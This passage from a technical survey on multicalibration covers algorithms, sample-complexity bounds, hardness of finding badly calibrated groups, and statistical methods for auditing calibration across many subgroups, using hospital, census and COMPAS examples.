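Multicalibration is harder because the sets being checked depend on the current scores, which depend on noise in the results of earlier checks. A correction that fitted noise moves particular patients to a new score, and the next check may be on exactly those patients. Guarantees for checks chosen in advance therefore no longer apply.

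Drawing fresh patients for every correction would take the hospital on the order of 10 billion labelled examples when α and γ are both 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues bring this down to about 10 million with differential privacy, which adds noise to answers about a dataset so that no single record affects them much. This also keeps the answers from depending much on the quirks of the sample. Their algorithm submits its current average score for a pair and usually gets back only a confirmation that the score is close enough. It gets a noisy estimate of the outcome rate only when the score is clearly wrong, which can happen no more often than there are corrections to make. The general bound is about log|G|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5) examples.

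### Why finding the worst group is hard

The algorithm checks every group in each pass, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. If the records contain 100 yes-or-no traits, choosing values for exactly four of them defines about 63 million groups. A class of small decision trees can be much larger.

A faster search would have to exploit the structure of the class, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this amounts to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. Their method labels each patient in one score interval with the outcome minus the score, and labels everyone else 0. If a group's scores in that interval are too low, membership in the group correlates with these labels. Whenever some function in the class has a correlation above ρ with the labels, a weak agnostic learner returns a function with a correlation above some smaller number τ. The learner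 is "agnostic" because the labels need not follow any rule in the class, and "weak" because a slight correlation is enough.

The returned function might not be a group in the class. The algorithm can still shift everyone's scores slightly in the direction of that function, which lowers the squared error, so the argument about when the process stops still holds.

They also prove the converse, that a fast multicalibration algorithm can be turned into a weak agnostic learner. The learner trains a multicalibrated predictor on the labels. If any large group in the class correlates with the labels, the predictions must reflect that correlation, so the learner can output the predictor. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors in 1/α and 1/γ. Agnostic learning is known to be difficult, and under standard cryptographic assumptions there are classes for which any multicalibration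 algorithm takes time at least |G|^t, for some constant t > 0.

The same obstacle applies to rich subgroup fairness. Auditing a classifier for it means finding a group whose error rate differs too much from the population's. As Okoroafor notes, Kearns and colleagues proved in 2018 that this is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning of the group class.

These are worst-case results, and a regression tree fitted to the errors may well find a badly scored group in a real dataset. But if a heuristic like this finds no such group, that is weak evidence that none exists.

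### Two players

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, describe multicalibration as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner proposes a predictor, and the adversary picks a group, a score interval and a direction of error (too high or too low). The learner's loss is the predictor's error in that direction on that group and interval. The learner's goal is a predictor that keeps this loss small whatever the adversary picks.

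Both players can use "no-regret" algorithms, whose average penalty over many rounds approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. A standard example is Hedge, which keeps a weight on each option and reduces it by a multiplicative factor whenever the option does badly. Using Hedge is difficult for the learner, which has to choose among all possible predictors. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by running, in principle, a separate copy of Hedge for each possible patient record. The number of rounds then doesn't depend on how many different records there are, and the learner's updates use no outcome data.

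If both players use no-regret algorithms, each round needs only a small amount of new data. But the guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, so the hospital has to pick one of the rounds' predictors at random each time it scores a patient. If the adversary instead searches for the worst violation in every round, the algorithm needs more data, but at least one round's predictor must be good by itself, and the hospital can find it with a small test sample. The 2018 algorithm uses this second approach, and its learner uses gradient descent.

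Haghtalab and colleagues bound the error separately for each pair of a group and a score interval. For a tolerance of ε per pair, the randomized version needs about 1/ε² examples. But the first section defines multicalibration error as a sum over all score values. With about 1/ε intervals, that sum can be about 1/ε times as large as the largest single error. Keeping it below ε therefore requires a tolerance of about ε² per pair, which raises the number of examples needed to about 1/ε⁴.

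### Boosting

Boosting builds a strong predictor out of many simple models, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Ye and Li (2026) set out a general version for multicalibration in *Multicalibration Boosting*. In each round, the analyst uses one part of the data to fit candidate corrections, such as small trees or ridge regressions, to the current errors. The analyst then uses a separate validation set to find the candidate that correlates most strongly with the errors. If that correlation is below a threshold, the process stops. Otherwise, the analyst adjusts the predictions by a small multiple of the candidate and begins another round.

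Ye and Li prove that after enough rounds, the final predictor is calibrated for combinations of all the functions the procedure can generate, which may be a much richer class than the analyst's starting class. They also find that further calibration can reduce overall accuracy, so it matters when the procedure stops.

In 2023 Globus-Harris and colleagues proposed a multicalibration algorithm that needs only ordinary regression. It relies on the fact that a predictor has low multicalibration error exactly when, among people who share a score, no function in the class predicts the outcome with noticeably lower squared error than the score does. The algorithm splits people by score, runs a regression on each part, and replaces the scores wherever the regression predicts better. It then rounds the new scores to a fixed grid of values and repeats the process.

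*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) discusses a drawback of rounding scores in every round. The regressions treat each interval separately, so the fit will be poor in an interval with few people. Wide intervals avoid this but make the scores coarser. The analyst has to choose the width in advance, and the harm from a bad choice may grow with each round.

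MCGrad, a method from the technology company Meta, does not use the repeated rounding. In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) build it on gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard tool for tabular data that adds up the outputs of many small trees. The trees take as input the features to be protected, such as age and country, and the prediction from the previous round. A tree can then split on "over 60" and on "previous score between 0.30 and 0.35", which gives the same kind of pair of group and score range that the 2018 algorithm checks, without anyone having to list the groups.

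One round of MCGrad works as follows:

1. Fit a set of boosted trees to the outcomes, using the features and the previous predictions, and add their output to the previous predictions on the log-odds scale.
2. Multiply the total by a constant, usually just above 1. Boosting deliberately takes small steps, which leaves the total slightly too small, and trees are bad at expressing a simple rescaling.
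3. Check the loss on validation data. If it has gone up, discard the round and stop. If not, use the new predictions as a feature in the next round.

Once the number of rounds is known, MCGrad runs that many on all the data. If the first round does not help, it returns the base model unchanged.

Using predictions as a feature creates a particular risk of overfitting. Among patients with very low scores, a small sample may contain no cases at all, and a tree could then lower their predicted risk almost to zero. MCGrad therefore requires the sum of p(1 − p) over the patients in each leaf of a tree to exceed a minimum, where p is a patient's score. A leaf needs far more patients to meet this minimum when their scores are near 0 or 1. A hundred patients with a score of 0.5 contribute 25 to the sum, but a hundred with a score of 0.01 contribute only about 1.

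The case for why this leads to multicalibration is short. After round t, no tree that uses the features and the old predictions should correlate with the remaining errors:

E[h(X, p_{t−1}(X)) · (Y − p_t(X))] ≈ 0.

Multicalibration requires the same thing with the new prediction p_t in both places. If the predictions settle, so that p_t and p_{t−1} are nearly equal, the two conditions coincide. Tax and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why many rounds should work. The intuition is incomplete because MCGrad stops when the validation loss stops falling, which may happen before the predictions have settled.

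Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyse a version that uses squared error instead of log loss, and prove a guarantee for the worst group if the trees are flexible enough. If a round can change a person's previous score u to u + η·b(x) for any group b and any step size η, the result is multiaccurate. If it can also limit the change to people whose score lies in a given interval, the result is multicalibrated after the scores are rounded once at the end.

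The number of rounds the procedure may need depends heavily on how flexible each round is. Suppose the procedure stops when a round lowers the squared error by less than s, so it runs for at most 1/s rounds. If a round can change only one of K intervals, the bound on the multicalibration error for ordinary groups is K√s + 1/K. With 40 intervals, getting this bound down to 0.05 requires an s so small that the procedure could run for up to 2.56 million rounds. If a round can raise some intervals and lower others at the same time, the bound improves to √s + 1/K, and the limit falls to 1,600 rounds. MCGrad fits many trees in each round, so it can make changes of the second kind.

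They also prove that the final rounding is necessary. If 1,000 patients all have a score of 0.30 and 300 of them have the outcome, the ECE is 0. Adding a different tiny amount to each score raises the ECE to 0.42, because each score then belongs to a single patient, whose outcome is either 0 or 1.

Even without rounding along the way, the trees have to be rich enough to isolate narrow score intervals, and richer trees take more data to fit. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon do not claim to improve on the bound of roughly 1/ε⁴ examples from earlier boosting analyses.

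Ordinary training sometimes produces multicalibration by itself. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite a theorem that a neural network with the lowest loss among networks of a given depth is multicalibrated for the groups whose membership a smaller network can compute. The theorem doesn't specify how much smaller that network must be.

### How many examples are necessary

The minimum amount of data needed was unknown for years. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) settled the question for the size-weighted error ε and converted earlier results to the same measure. The table combines its figures with two later results. It omits constants and logarithms, so the last column is useful for comparing methods but not for deciding how many patients a hospital should recruit.

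| Task or method | Examples needed | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration, no groups | 1/ε² | 400 |
| 2018 algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 1.28 billion |
| Regression boosting (2023) | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 trillion |
| Game methods, deterministic predictor | 1/ε⁶ | 64 million |
| Game methods, randomized predictor | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
| Best possible, randomized predictor (April 2026) | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Best possible, deterministic predictor (June 2026) | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
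| Through an ERM oracle, VC dimension d (October 2026) | d/ε³ | 8,000 × d |

Plain calibration takes little data and computation because a predictor can give everyone the same score, the overall rate. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 examples.

The exponent 3 comes from balancing rounding error against chance error. Suppose a predictor knows each patient's true risk and rounds it to one of m values. The rounding error is at most 1/m. If there are n patients, each value goes to about n/m of them, and their observed rate differs from the true one by about √(m/n) through chance. With 20 values and 8,000 patients, each value has 400 patients, and both errors are about 0.05. Using more values reduces the rounding error but increases the chance error, and using fewer does the opposite.

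That explains why 1/ε³ is a natural target, but a cleverer predictor might still do better. The lower bound in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* rules this out with a hard case. Imagine m types of patient, equally common and ordered by risk, with m roughly 1/ε. Risk rises from type to type like a staircase, but a hidden pattern makes some steps slightly higher and others slightly lower. The proof has three parts:

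1. Because risk rises with type, the patients whose risk is below a given score are always the ones below some cutoff in the ordering. A small collection of groups can approximate every such cutoff. Scores that are too high for some types and too low for others therefore can't cancel out in all the groups, and a multicalibrated predictor has to be close to the true risk for most patients.
2. The possible patterns differ from one another in many places, so a predictor that close to the truth reveals which pattern is the real one.
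3. There are exponentially many patterns, so identifying one takes about m bits of information. Each patient's outcome supplies only about 1/m² of a bit, because the risks under different patterns differ by only about 1/m. The total is about m³ patients.

At ε = 0.05, this means distinguishing risks that differ by about 5 percentage points, which takes about 400 patients for each of 20 types. The bound also applies to randomized predictors and to learners with unlimited computing power.

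The lower bound doesn't apply to a fixed, short list of groups. The groups divide the population into at most 2^|G| cells, and the learner can estimate the outcome rate in every cell using about 2^|G|/ε² examples in total. At ε = 0.05, four overlapping groups need at most 16 × 400 = 6,400 examples, fewer than the 8,000 in the table. Five may need 12,800, and twenty may need over 400 million. Groups that don't overlap create far fewer cells, so twenty of them need only about 8,400 examples. The lower bound applies when the list grows as ε shrinks, even if only like a power of log(1/ε).

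A very long list of groups requires little extra data. Noarov and Roth's algorithm needs about 1/ε³ + log|G|/ε² examples, or about 15,000 for the 63 million four-trait groups. But it still has to go through all 63 million groups.

### Giving identical patients the same score

The predictor in the April result is randomized, so it could give two patients with identical records different scores. Noarov and Roth point out that this complicates auditing and is hard to reconcile with the idea of a trustworthy prediction. The obvious remedy is to make the random choices once, in advance, and keep them.

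Their counterexample shows why this can fail. Suppose half of all patients have one record and never have the outcome, while the other half have a second record and always do. A predictor gives each patient in the first group a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and a score of 2/3 otherwise. It gives each patient in the second group a score of 2/3 with probability 2/3, and a score of 1/3 otherwise. A third of the patients who get 1/3 have the outcome, as do two thirds of those who get 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. If the random choice is instead made once for each record and then kept, all patients with the same record get the same score, and the ECE is at least 1/6 whichever scores were chosen.

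At ε = 0.05, the difficult records are those shared by between about 0.01% and 5% of patients. They are too common for the effects of the fixed coins to average out, and too rare for the hospital to estimate their outcome rates directly, which would make coins unnecessary. Noarov and Roth handle them by splitting the sample into three parts. They use the first to compute a range for each record's outcome rate, which is narrower the more often the record appears. They use the second to train a randomized predictor that has to stay near those ranges, which leaves less randomness where it would do harm. They use the third to divide the rare records into small cells, and all records in a cell share a coin toss. The resulting predictor is deterministic and needs no more data than the randomized one, up to logarithmic factors.

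### The price of using an oracle

Okoroafor studies classes that are too large to go through, which the learner can reach only through an ERM oracle, the kind of learning oracle described in the first section. His algorithm needs about d/ε³ examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Earlier methods of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷. A learner that can go through the whole class needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε². For d = 20 and ε = 0.05, that is 16,000 examples, compared with 160,000 for Okoroafor's algorithm.

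Okoroafor proves that when d is between about 1/ε and some power of 1/ε, the difference is unavoidable: every learner that makes a reasonable number of oracle calls needs about d/ε³ examples. The classes in the proof contain hidden parameters, so the theorem is about what a learner can find out through an oracle and doesn't show that any familiar class, such as small decision trees, needs this many examples. The bound on his algorithm's oracle calls is large, at d/ε⁶, or 1.28 billion in the same example. He also shows that for some classes, computing the multicalibration error of a finished predictor is harder than learning a new one.

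Weaker goals require fewer examples. For instance, a hospital that only wants good decisions for a known family of losses can learn an omnipredictor directly. Noarov and Roth show that this takes about 1/ε² examples times a measure of how complex the losses and decision rules are.

### Predictions made one at a time

In the online setting, the hospital scores each patient before seeing later outcomes, and future patients may not resemble past ones. An adversary may even choose the outcomes. Researchers measure the total calibration error after T patients.

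For plain calibration, the best achievable total error is unknown but lies between T^0.544 and slightly less than T^(2/3). *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration is strictly harder and that the best possible total is T^(2/3), which existing algorithms reach up to logarithmic factors. For 8,000 patients, T^(2/3) is 400, or 0.05 per patient, the same trade-off as for a fixed sample. The April upper bound comes from running an online algorithm once through the sample, keeping the rule from every step, and averaging the rules into a randomized predictor.

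The simplest version of the proof tells the forecaster each patient's true risk and uses three groups that don't overlap: patients whose score is well above their risk, patients whose score is well below it, and everyone else. A forecaster who reports the true risks accumulates random noise in the last group, and one who adjusts the scores to cancel that noise builds up a bias in one of the other two. Three groups are enough because membership depends on the score, so the forecaster can't sort patients by group before scoring them. When membership depends only on the patient's record, the forecaster can sort patients first and calibrate each combination of groups separately. For a fixed list of groups G, the error is then at most 2^|G| times that of plain calibration. To make record-based groups equally hard, the proof uses a list that grows like the cube of log T.

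### Assumptions that practice breaks

Almost every guarantee for learning from a fixed sample assumes independent draws from one population. Hospital records often violate this assumption. If 800 patients account for 8,000 visits, the outcomes of those visits may carry little more information than 800 independent outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that they use independence only to show that sample averages are close to true ones, so mildly dependent data would also work if the averages were still close, but someone has to show this for the data at hand. The online algorithms don't need independence, but their guarantees cover only the patients already scored.

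The theorems also assume either fresh data or a carefully protected sample, but practical boosting methods reuse one validation set in every round. Ye and Li's procedure picks the worst violation on the same validation data each time, and Tax and colleagues use a single validation split to choose the number of rounds. Each reuse fits the predictor slightly to that set's noise.

Okoroafor's algorithm can use an approximate oracle, but only if the oracle's answers are always within a known distance of the best. Tree-growing software chooses one split at a time and has no such guarantee. If the software misses a badly scored group, the loop ends early, and that group's scores can remain as wrong as they were at the start.

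A minimum share γ, or weighting by size, leaves small groups with little protection. For the group in the previous section with 0.5% of the population, a guarantee of 5 points requires a size-weighted error of 0.00025, and at that level 1/ε³ is 64 billion examples. Haghtalab and colleagues give an algorithm whose tolerance shrinks only with the square root of a group's share. The permitted error inside this group is then 14 times the nominal tolerance instead of 200 times, but the algorithm needs more data. A hospital that already knows which small group it is worried about can use less data. It can estimate that group's overall rate to within about 5 points from 400 of its members, or some 80,000 patients if it samples the whole population at random.

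## Measuring calibration in many groups with limited data

A hospital that already has a risk score may only want to know whether the score is calibrated in the groups the hospital cares about. It compares the scores with a limited number of recorded outcomes. Outcomes vary by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated score will appear to have some error, and the apparent error grows as the hospital checks more and smaller groups.

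### The measured error of a perfect model

Suppose a group has 500 patients with scores close to 0.30, and every score is exactly right. The hospital sorts the patients by score into ten bins of 50 and computes the ECE, the average gap between predicted and observed rates. In each bin the observed rate has a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065.

The size of a normally distributed error is on average about 0.8 standard errors, so the hospital will measure an ECE of about 0.05, or 5 percentage points, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

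With B bins, n people and an outcome rate r, this noise floor is about 0.8 × √(B·r(1 − r)/n). Halving it takes four times as many people. For an outcome rate of 0.3, the formula gives these values:

| People in the group | Floor with ten bins | Floor with five bins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

Subtracting the floor from the measured ECE does not give the true error. If the scores of the 500 patients are 5 points too low in every bin, the measured ECE averages 0.066, only about 0.015 more than for the perfect model. Subtraction would therefore miss more than two thirds of the true error of 0.05.

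Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, measured this kind of noise on simulated outcomes, whose true probabilities are known. In one setting, a company defaults when its obligations exceed its resources plus a random adjustment. The model is given some of the relevant facts, such as cash generation, but never the adjustment. The true probability of default given those facts can be computed exactly. They used ten score intervals and 45 groups (53 in a second setting, about peer review), and recorded the largest size-weighted error in any combination of group and interval. The true probabilities had a positive error at every sample size they tried, although it shrank as the sample grew. The measure was still useful for comparing models, since a constant prediction had a much larger error than a logistic regression.

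### The worst of many groups

Most experiments report the worst-group calibration error, which is the largest calibration error measured in any listed group. Taking the largest of many noisy estimates further raises the error measured for even a perfect model. In the example with 500 patients and ten bins, a perfect model's ECE has a standard deviation of about 0.012 across samples. If the hospital checks 20 separate groups of this size, the largest ECE will typically be about 0.08. With 100 groups it will be about 0.09, and with 1,000 about 0.10.

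Unequal group sizes make this worse. Suppose a perfect model is checked on 19 groups of 5,000 people and one group of 200. The worst-group figure will be about 0.08, and it will almost always come from the group of 200. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model treats this group badly, when the figure is high only because the group is small. For the same reason, worst-group figures from studies with different lists of groups aren't comparable.

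### Bins, kernels and running totals

The binned ECE of a group of n people is

Σ_b (n_b/n) · |ȳ_b − p̄_b|,

where n_b is the number of people in bin b, ȳ_b their outcome rate and p̄_b their average score. Bins can hide errors as well as create them. If half the people in a bin have a score of 0.31 and an outcome rate of 39%, and the other half have a score of 0.39 and a rate of 31%, the bin's gap is zero even though every score is off by 8 points. Narrower bins would reveal the problem, but they contain fewer people and so have more noise.

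A smoothed ECE replaces the bins with a bell-shaped weight K_h of width h:

∫ |(1/n) Σ_i K_h(t − p_i) · (y_i − p_i)| dt.

Here a patient with a score of 0.30 also counts, with less weight, towards the error at 0.29 and 0.31. This removes the arbitrary bin edges, but the analyst still has to choose h, with the same trade-off between noise and detail. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that no method based on bins or kernels can avoid this trade-off.

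A theoretical argument also supports smoothing. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies how much decision-makers could gain by adjusting a model's scores before acting on them. If the adjustment can be any function of the score with a limited slope, no finite sample is enough to audit this gain. Auditing becomes manageable if the decision-makers' losses also change only gradually with the prediction. The gain is then closely tied to the "smooth calibration error", which is the largest average of w(p)·(Y − p) over all weights w that change gradually with the score.

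Guy and colleagues prefer a measure that needs neither bins nor a width. Sort the group's members by score, and keep a running total of outcomes minus scores. The cumulative measure is the largest change in this total over any interval of scores, divided by the number of people in the group:

D = max over i ≤ j of (1/n) · |Σ_{k=i..j} (y_k − p_k)|.

For example, suppose a group of 500 people has 30 more cases than predicted among those with scores between 0.20 and 0.40. If no other interval has a larger surplus or shortfall, D is 30/500 = 0.06.

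This measure has a noise floor too, but a known one. If the scores are perfect, the running total is a random walk, and its final value divided by n has the standard deviation

σ = √(Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)) / n.

The average value of D is then about 1.6σ. For 500 patients with scores near 0.30, σ is about 0.02, so the floor is about 0.033, compared with 0.05 for the ECE with ten bins.

The ECE and the cumulative measure can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a hospital tests two models on the same 10,000 patients, with scores near 0.30 that fall into ten equal bins. The first model's scores are 4 points too low in every bin. The second model's scores are 6 points too low in one bin, 6 points too high in the next, and so on. Leaving out sampling noise, the results are:

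| | ECE | D | D/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, 4 points too low throughout | 0.04 | 0.04 | 8.7 |
| Second model, 6 points off in alternating directions | 0.06 | 0.006 | 1.3 |

The first model has the better ECE, but the second does far better on the cumulative measure. The second model's D is below 1.6σ, the average a perfectly calibrated model would get from noise alone, so the cumulative measure would probably miss its errors. A binned check would find them easily, because a 6-point gap in a bin of 1,000 patients is about four standard errors.

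The more useful ranking depends on the decision. A hospital planning how many beds it needs should prefer the second model, because the first underestimates the number of cases by 400. The second model would be more misleading for a hospital that chooses a different treatment for each level of risk.

### How large the error is, and how strong the evidence

Tax and colleagues point out that D measures how large the miscalibration is, while D/σ measures how strong the evidence is that there is any. In their example, two models both have a D of 0.05, but this is 20σ for one and only 2σ for the other, which could easily be chance. With scores near 0.30, 20σ and 2σ correspond to about 33,600 and 336 people. D/σ is therefore a poor way to compare models tested on different datasets, because the same error gives a larger D/σ on a larger test set.

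To cover many groups at once, Guy and colleagues compute D and σ for each group k and for the whole population, which they number 0, and take

M = max over k of D_k · σ_0/σ_k.

Dividing by σ_k keeps tiny, noisy groups from dominating, and multiplying by σ_0 returns the result to the scale of D for the whole population. If scores are similar across groups, a group with 1% of the population has σ_0/σ_k of about 0.1, so an error of 30 percentage points there contributes only 0.03 to M. This is more than the 0.003 it would contribute to a size-weighted error, but still easy to overlook. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that when the population as a whole is badly calibrated, M tends to reflect that rather than the errors in smaller groups. Tax and colleagues leave out σ_0 and report the largest D_k/σ_k, so their figures are multiples of σ and can't be compared directly with M.

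A test on census data shows how much the scaling matters. Guy and colleagues trained a model to predict which of 134,094 Californian households had a tablet computer. They recalibrated it with isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with a rising step function fitted to the outcomes. They measured the results on held-out households, using 1,000 groups generated by randomly splitting the data on recorded features. Groups could have as few as ten members.

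| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| D for the whole population | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Average D for a perfect model, whole population | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Largest D in any group, unscaled | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Average D for a perfect model, in that group | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| M | 0.057 | 0.017 |

Recalibration reduced classification mistakes and brought the model's errors across the whole population down to no more than chance would produce. But the largest unscaled error rose from 0.41 to 0.53. Guy and colleagues think the unscaled figure is mostly noise from the smallest groups. They found the same pattern in 72 other combinations of model, recalibration method and outcome.

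The scaled figure should also be compared with what chance alone would produce. After recalibration, M was about 6.1 times σ_0. If 1,000 separate groups were all perfectly calibrated and large enough for the normal approximation, the largest D/σ among them would typically be about 3.8, so at least some of the remaining error is probably real. In a smaller test on 10,680 households in Orange County, the figure after recalibration was 4.5, which is much weaker evidence than it would be for a single group. The worst group in that test was defined by language, the sexes of the householders, whether the survey had filled in a missing answer about telephones, and two technical variables from the survey's design, so the finding has no obvious practical use.

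### Testing a model that someone else trained

A regulator checking a vendor's model against a class of groups too large to list has to search for the group on which the model does worst. Okoroafor studied how hard this is when the regulator can search with an ERM oracle.

Finding the worst group is hard even with the oracle. The ordinary multicalibration error adds up the sizes of a group's errors at every score, whether the scores are too high or too low. If the regulator knew in advance that the worst group's scores were too low at 0.30 and too high at 0.60, one call to the oracle would find that group. Otherwise, the regulator has to try every combination of directions, and a model with m different scores has 2^m of them.

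Okoroafor proves that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no efficient algorithm can always estimate the ordinary error to within a small constant factor. He shows that a fast method for estimating the error could also solve MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two sets with as many links as possible between them. Each node becomes a score, and the choice of direction at that score determines which set the node belongs to. Even approximating MAX-CUT beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard, which is why the result also rules out close estimates of the error. It holds even for some classes in which the oracle itself is very fast.

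Swap multicalibration, the stricter version in which the worst group may differ from score to score, is much easier to check. For each score separately, the regulator searches once for the group for which the score is too low by the largest amount, and once for the group for which it is too high by the largest amount. The table shows what the checks require for a model with m = 20 scores, a class of VC dimension d = 20 and a tolerance of ε = 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithms.

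| Quantity estimated | Oracle calls | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, to within ε | 2^m, about 1 million | (d + m)/ε² = 16,000 |
| Ordinary error, to within a factor of √m (here 4.5), plus or minus ε | fewer than 4m = 80 | d/ε² = 8,000 |
| Swap error, to within ε | 2m = 40 | md/ε² = 160,000 |

The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a model with a low swap error also has a low ordinary error. But the swap error can be up to m times larger. If the regulator measures a swap error of 0.20 for a model with 20 scores, the ordinary error could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20, before allowing for sampling error. The approximation in the second row can instead be too low, and the true error may be several times larger. A high estimate therefore reveals a real problem, but a low estimate doesn't rule one out.

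These limits matter most for models with many different scores. If a vendor reports only ten levels of risk, the exhaustive search is practical because it takes 2^10, or 1,024, oracle calls. The regulator could also round the scores to ten levels, but it would then be testing a slightly different model from the one in use.

In practice the regulator will have to replace the oracle with a heuristic, such as growing a decision tree on the errors, which can miss badly scored groups. In the earlier example, where only blue men and green women have the outcome and the model gives everyone 0.5, splitting by colour alone or by sex alone shows no difference in average error. A program that stops when no single split helps will report no violations, although the model is off by 50 percentage points for everyone.

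Ye and Li therefore distinguish the class of functions that an auditor searches from the class for which a model is multicalibrated. A search that finds no miscalibration supports a claim about the functions it examined and combinations of them, but not about every group the auditor had in mind.

A search can also fail for lack of data. Suppose a group of 100 people has scores of 0.30 when the correct score is 0.40. An auditor who tests only this group, at the usual 5% significance level, has nearly a 60% chance of detecting the error. If the auditor instead tests 1,000 groups and adjusts the threshold to avoid false alarms, that chance falls below 5%.

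### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Adjusting for the number of groups also widens confidence intervals. Suppose a group of 500 patients has an average score of 0.30 and an observed rate of 36%. An ordinary 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 10 points. If this is one of 20 groups and the hospital wants 95% confidence that all 20 intervals contain the true gaps, a simple correction widens the interval to between −0.5 and 12.5 points, which includes zero.

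Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, give a method that works for much larger collections of groups, including infinite ones with a finite VC dimension. It needs only the model's predictions on data held out from training, along with the outcomes. For each group it compares the average of some measure, such as the false positive rate, with a target. An auditor can apply it to calibration by using the outcome minus the score as the measure, zero as the target, and each combination of group and score range as a separate group. The method has four steps:

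1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement.
2. For every group, compute how far the result has moved from the original one, scaled for the group's size, and record the largest movement.
3. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of the recorded movements stay below.
4. Use that value to set the width of every group's bound.

Because the second step records the largest movement in any group, the bounds hold for all the groups together. The method also accounts for overlap between groups, unlike the simple correction.

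The method would not work for very small groups without an adjustment, because their results vary too much from sample to sample. Cherian and Candès therefore widen the bounds faster for groups below a chosen share of the population, 1% in their experiments. A bound's width is proportional to 1/√share above this threshold, as in an ordinary confidence interval, and to 1/share² below it. A group with 0.5% of the population then gets a bound four times as wide as a group with 1%, and a group with 0.1% gets one 100 times as wide. There is no formal minimum group size, but below the threshold the bounds soon become too wide to be useful.

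The bounds are fairly loose even for large groups. In one simulation, Cherian and Candès used 4,000 data points to check prediction intervals meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. They checked 1,275 overlapping groups, each covering part of the range of a single feature. They could say with 95% confidence that the intervals contained the outcome at least 80.2% of the time in every group covering a fifth of the range. The guarantee is also exact only for large samples. In another simulation, bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 81% of trials with 200 data points and 88% with 1,600.

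An auditor who wants a list of groups to investigate can accept a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. Cherian and Candès applied this to the COMPAS risk tool, using records of 6,781 defendants grouped by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and allowed 10% of the flags to be false. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among African-American defendants it flagged the younger ones. Comparing races alone would miss this pattern by age. The theory behind these flags assumes that no group is vanishingly small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also proposes confidence intervals for intersecting groups, and warns that extremely small ones remain a statistical problem.

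### What a sound report should contain

A report on calibration across groups should give the number of people and the number of cases in each group, not just the size of the whole test set. A group of 500 people with an outcome rate of 1% has about five cases, and its measured calibration depends almost entirely on those five people. The report should also describe how the auditor chose or searched for the groups, and give intervals that account for the number of groups.

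The auditor should compare the measured error with the error a perfectly calibrated model would show on the same data. For any measure of error, this can be estimated by simulation. The auditor keeps everyone's scores and group memberships, replaces each real outcome with a random one drawn using the person's score as the probability, and recomputes the error, including any search for the worst group. Repeating this 1,000 times shows the range of errors that chance alone would produce. If the real worst-group error is 0.09 and most of the simulated ones lie between 0.07 and 0.11, the data give no evidence of miscalibration. The model could still be miscalibrated, so the auditor also needs the intervals to show how large an error could have gone unnoticed.

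Finally, the auditor should measure the error on data that was not used to train the model, correct its scores or choose the groups. If the groups come from a search, Cherian and Candès recommend using one part of the audit data to find the groups and the other to test them. Reused data can hide errors. Suppose the hospital takes the group of 500 patients with perfectly calibrated scores and adjusts the scores in each of the ten bins to match the bin's observed rate. On the same 500 patients, the ECE falls from 0.05 to exactly zero. But the adjustment has only fitted noise, so the true error has risen from zero to about 0.05, and a fresh sample of 500 patients would give an ECE of about 0.07.

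## Controlled experiments with short lists of named groups

A hospital that corrects its risk score has to hold back labelled records to do so, which leaves fewer for training the model. Correction is worthwhile only if it works better than training on all the data and leaving the scores uncorrected. The theorems don't settle whether it does, because a well-trained model may already be as well calibrated as the theorems guarantee a corrected one will be. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon ask directly whether correction is worth the lost training data. Most experiments on the question check a short list of groups that the researchers named in advance, such as women or people over 60.

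### The largest comparison

Earlier tests of multicalibration on real data mostly covered one or two datasets, or compared correction methods with one another but not with an uncorrected model trained on the same amount of data. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets:

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Records | Groups | Records in smallest group |
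|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income (US census survey, California) | Income above $50,000 | 195,665 | 9 | 1,294 |
| Bank Marketing (Portugal) | Client opens a term deposit | 45,211 | 15 | 1,487 |
| Credit Default (Taiwan) | Default on card debt | 30,000 | 13 | 225 |
| HMDA (Texas mortgage applications) | Application accepted | 114,185 | 12 | 1,019 |
| MEPS (US medical survey) | Ten or more medical visits | 11,079 | 14 | 704 |
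| CelebA (photographs) | Hair colour | 202,599 | 18 | 8,701 |
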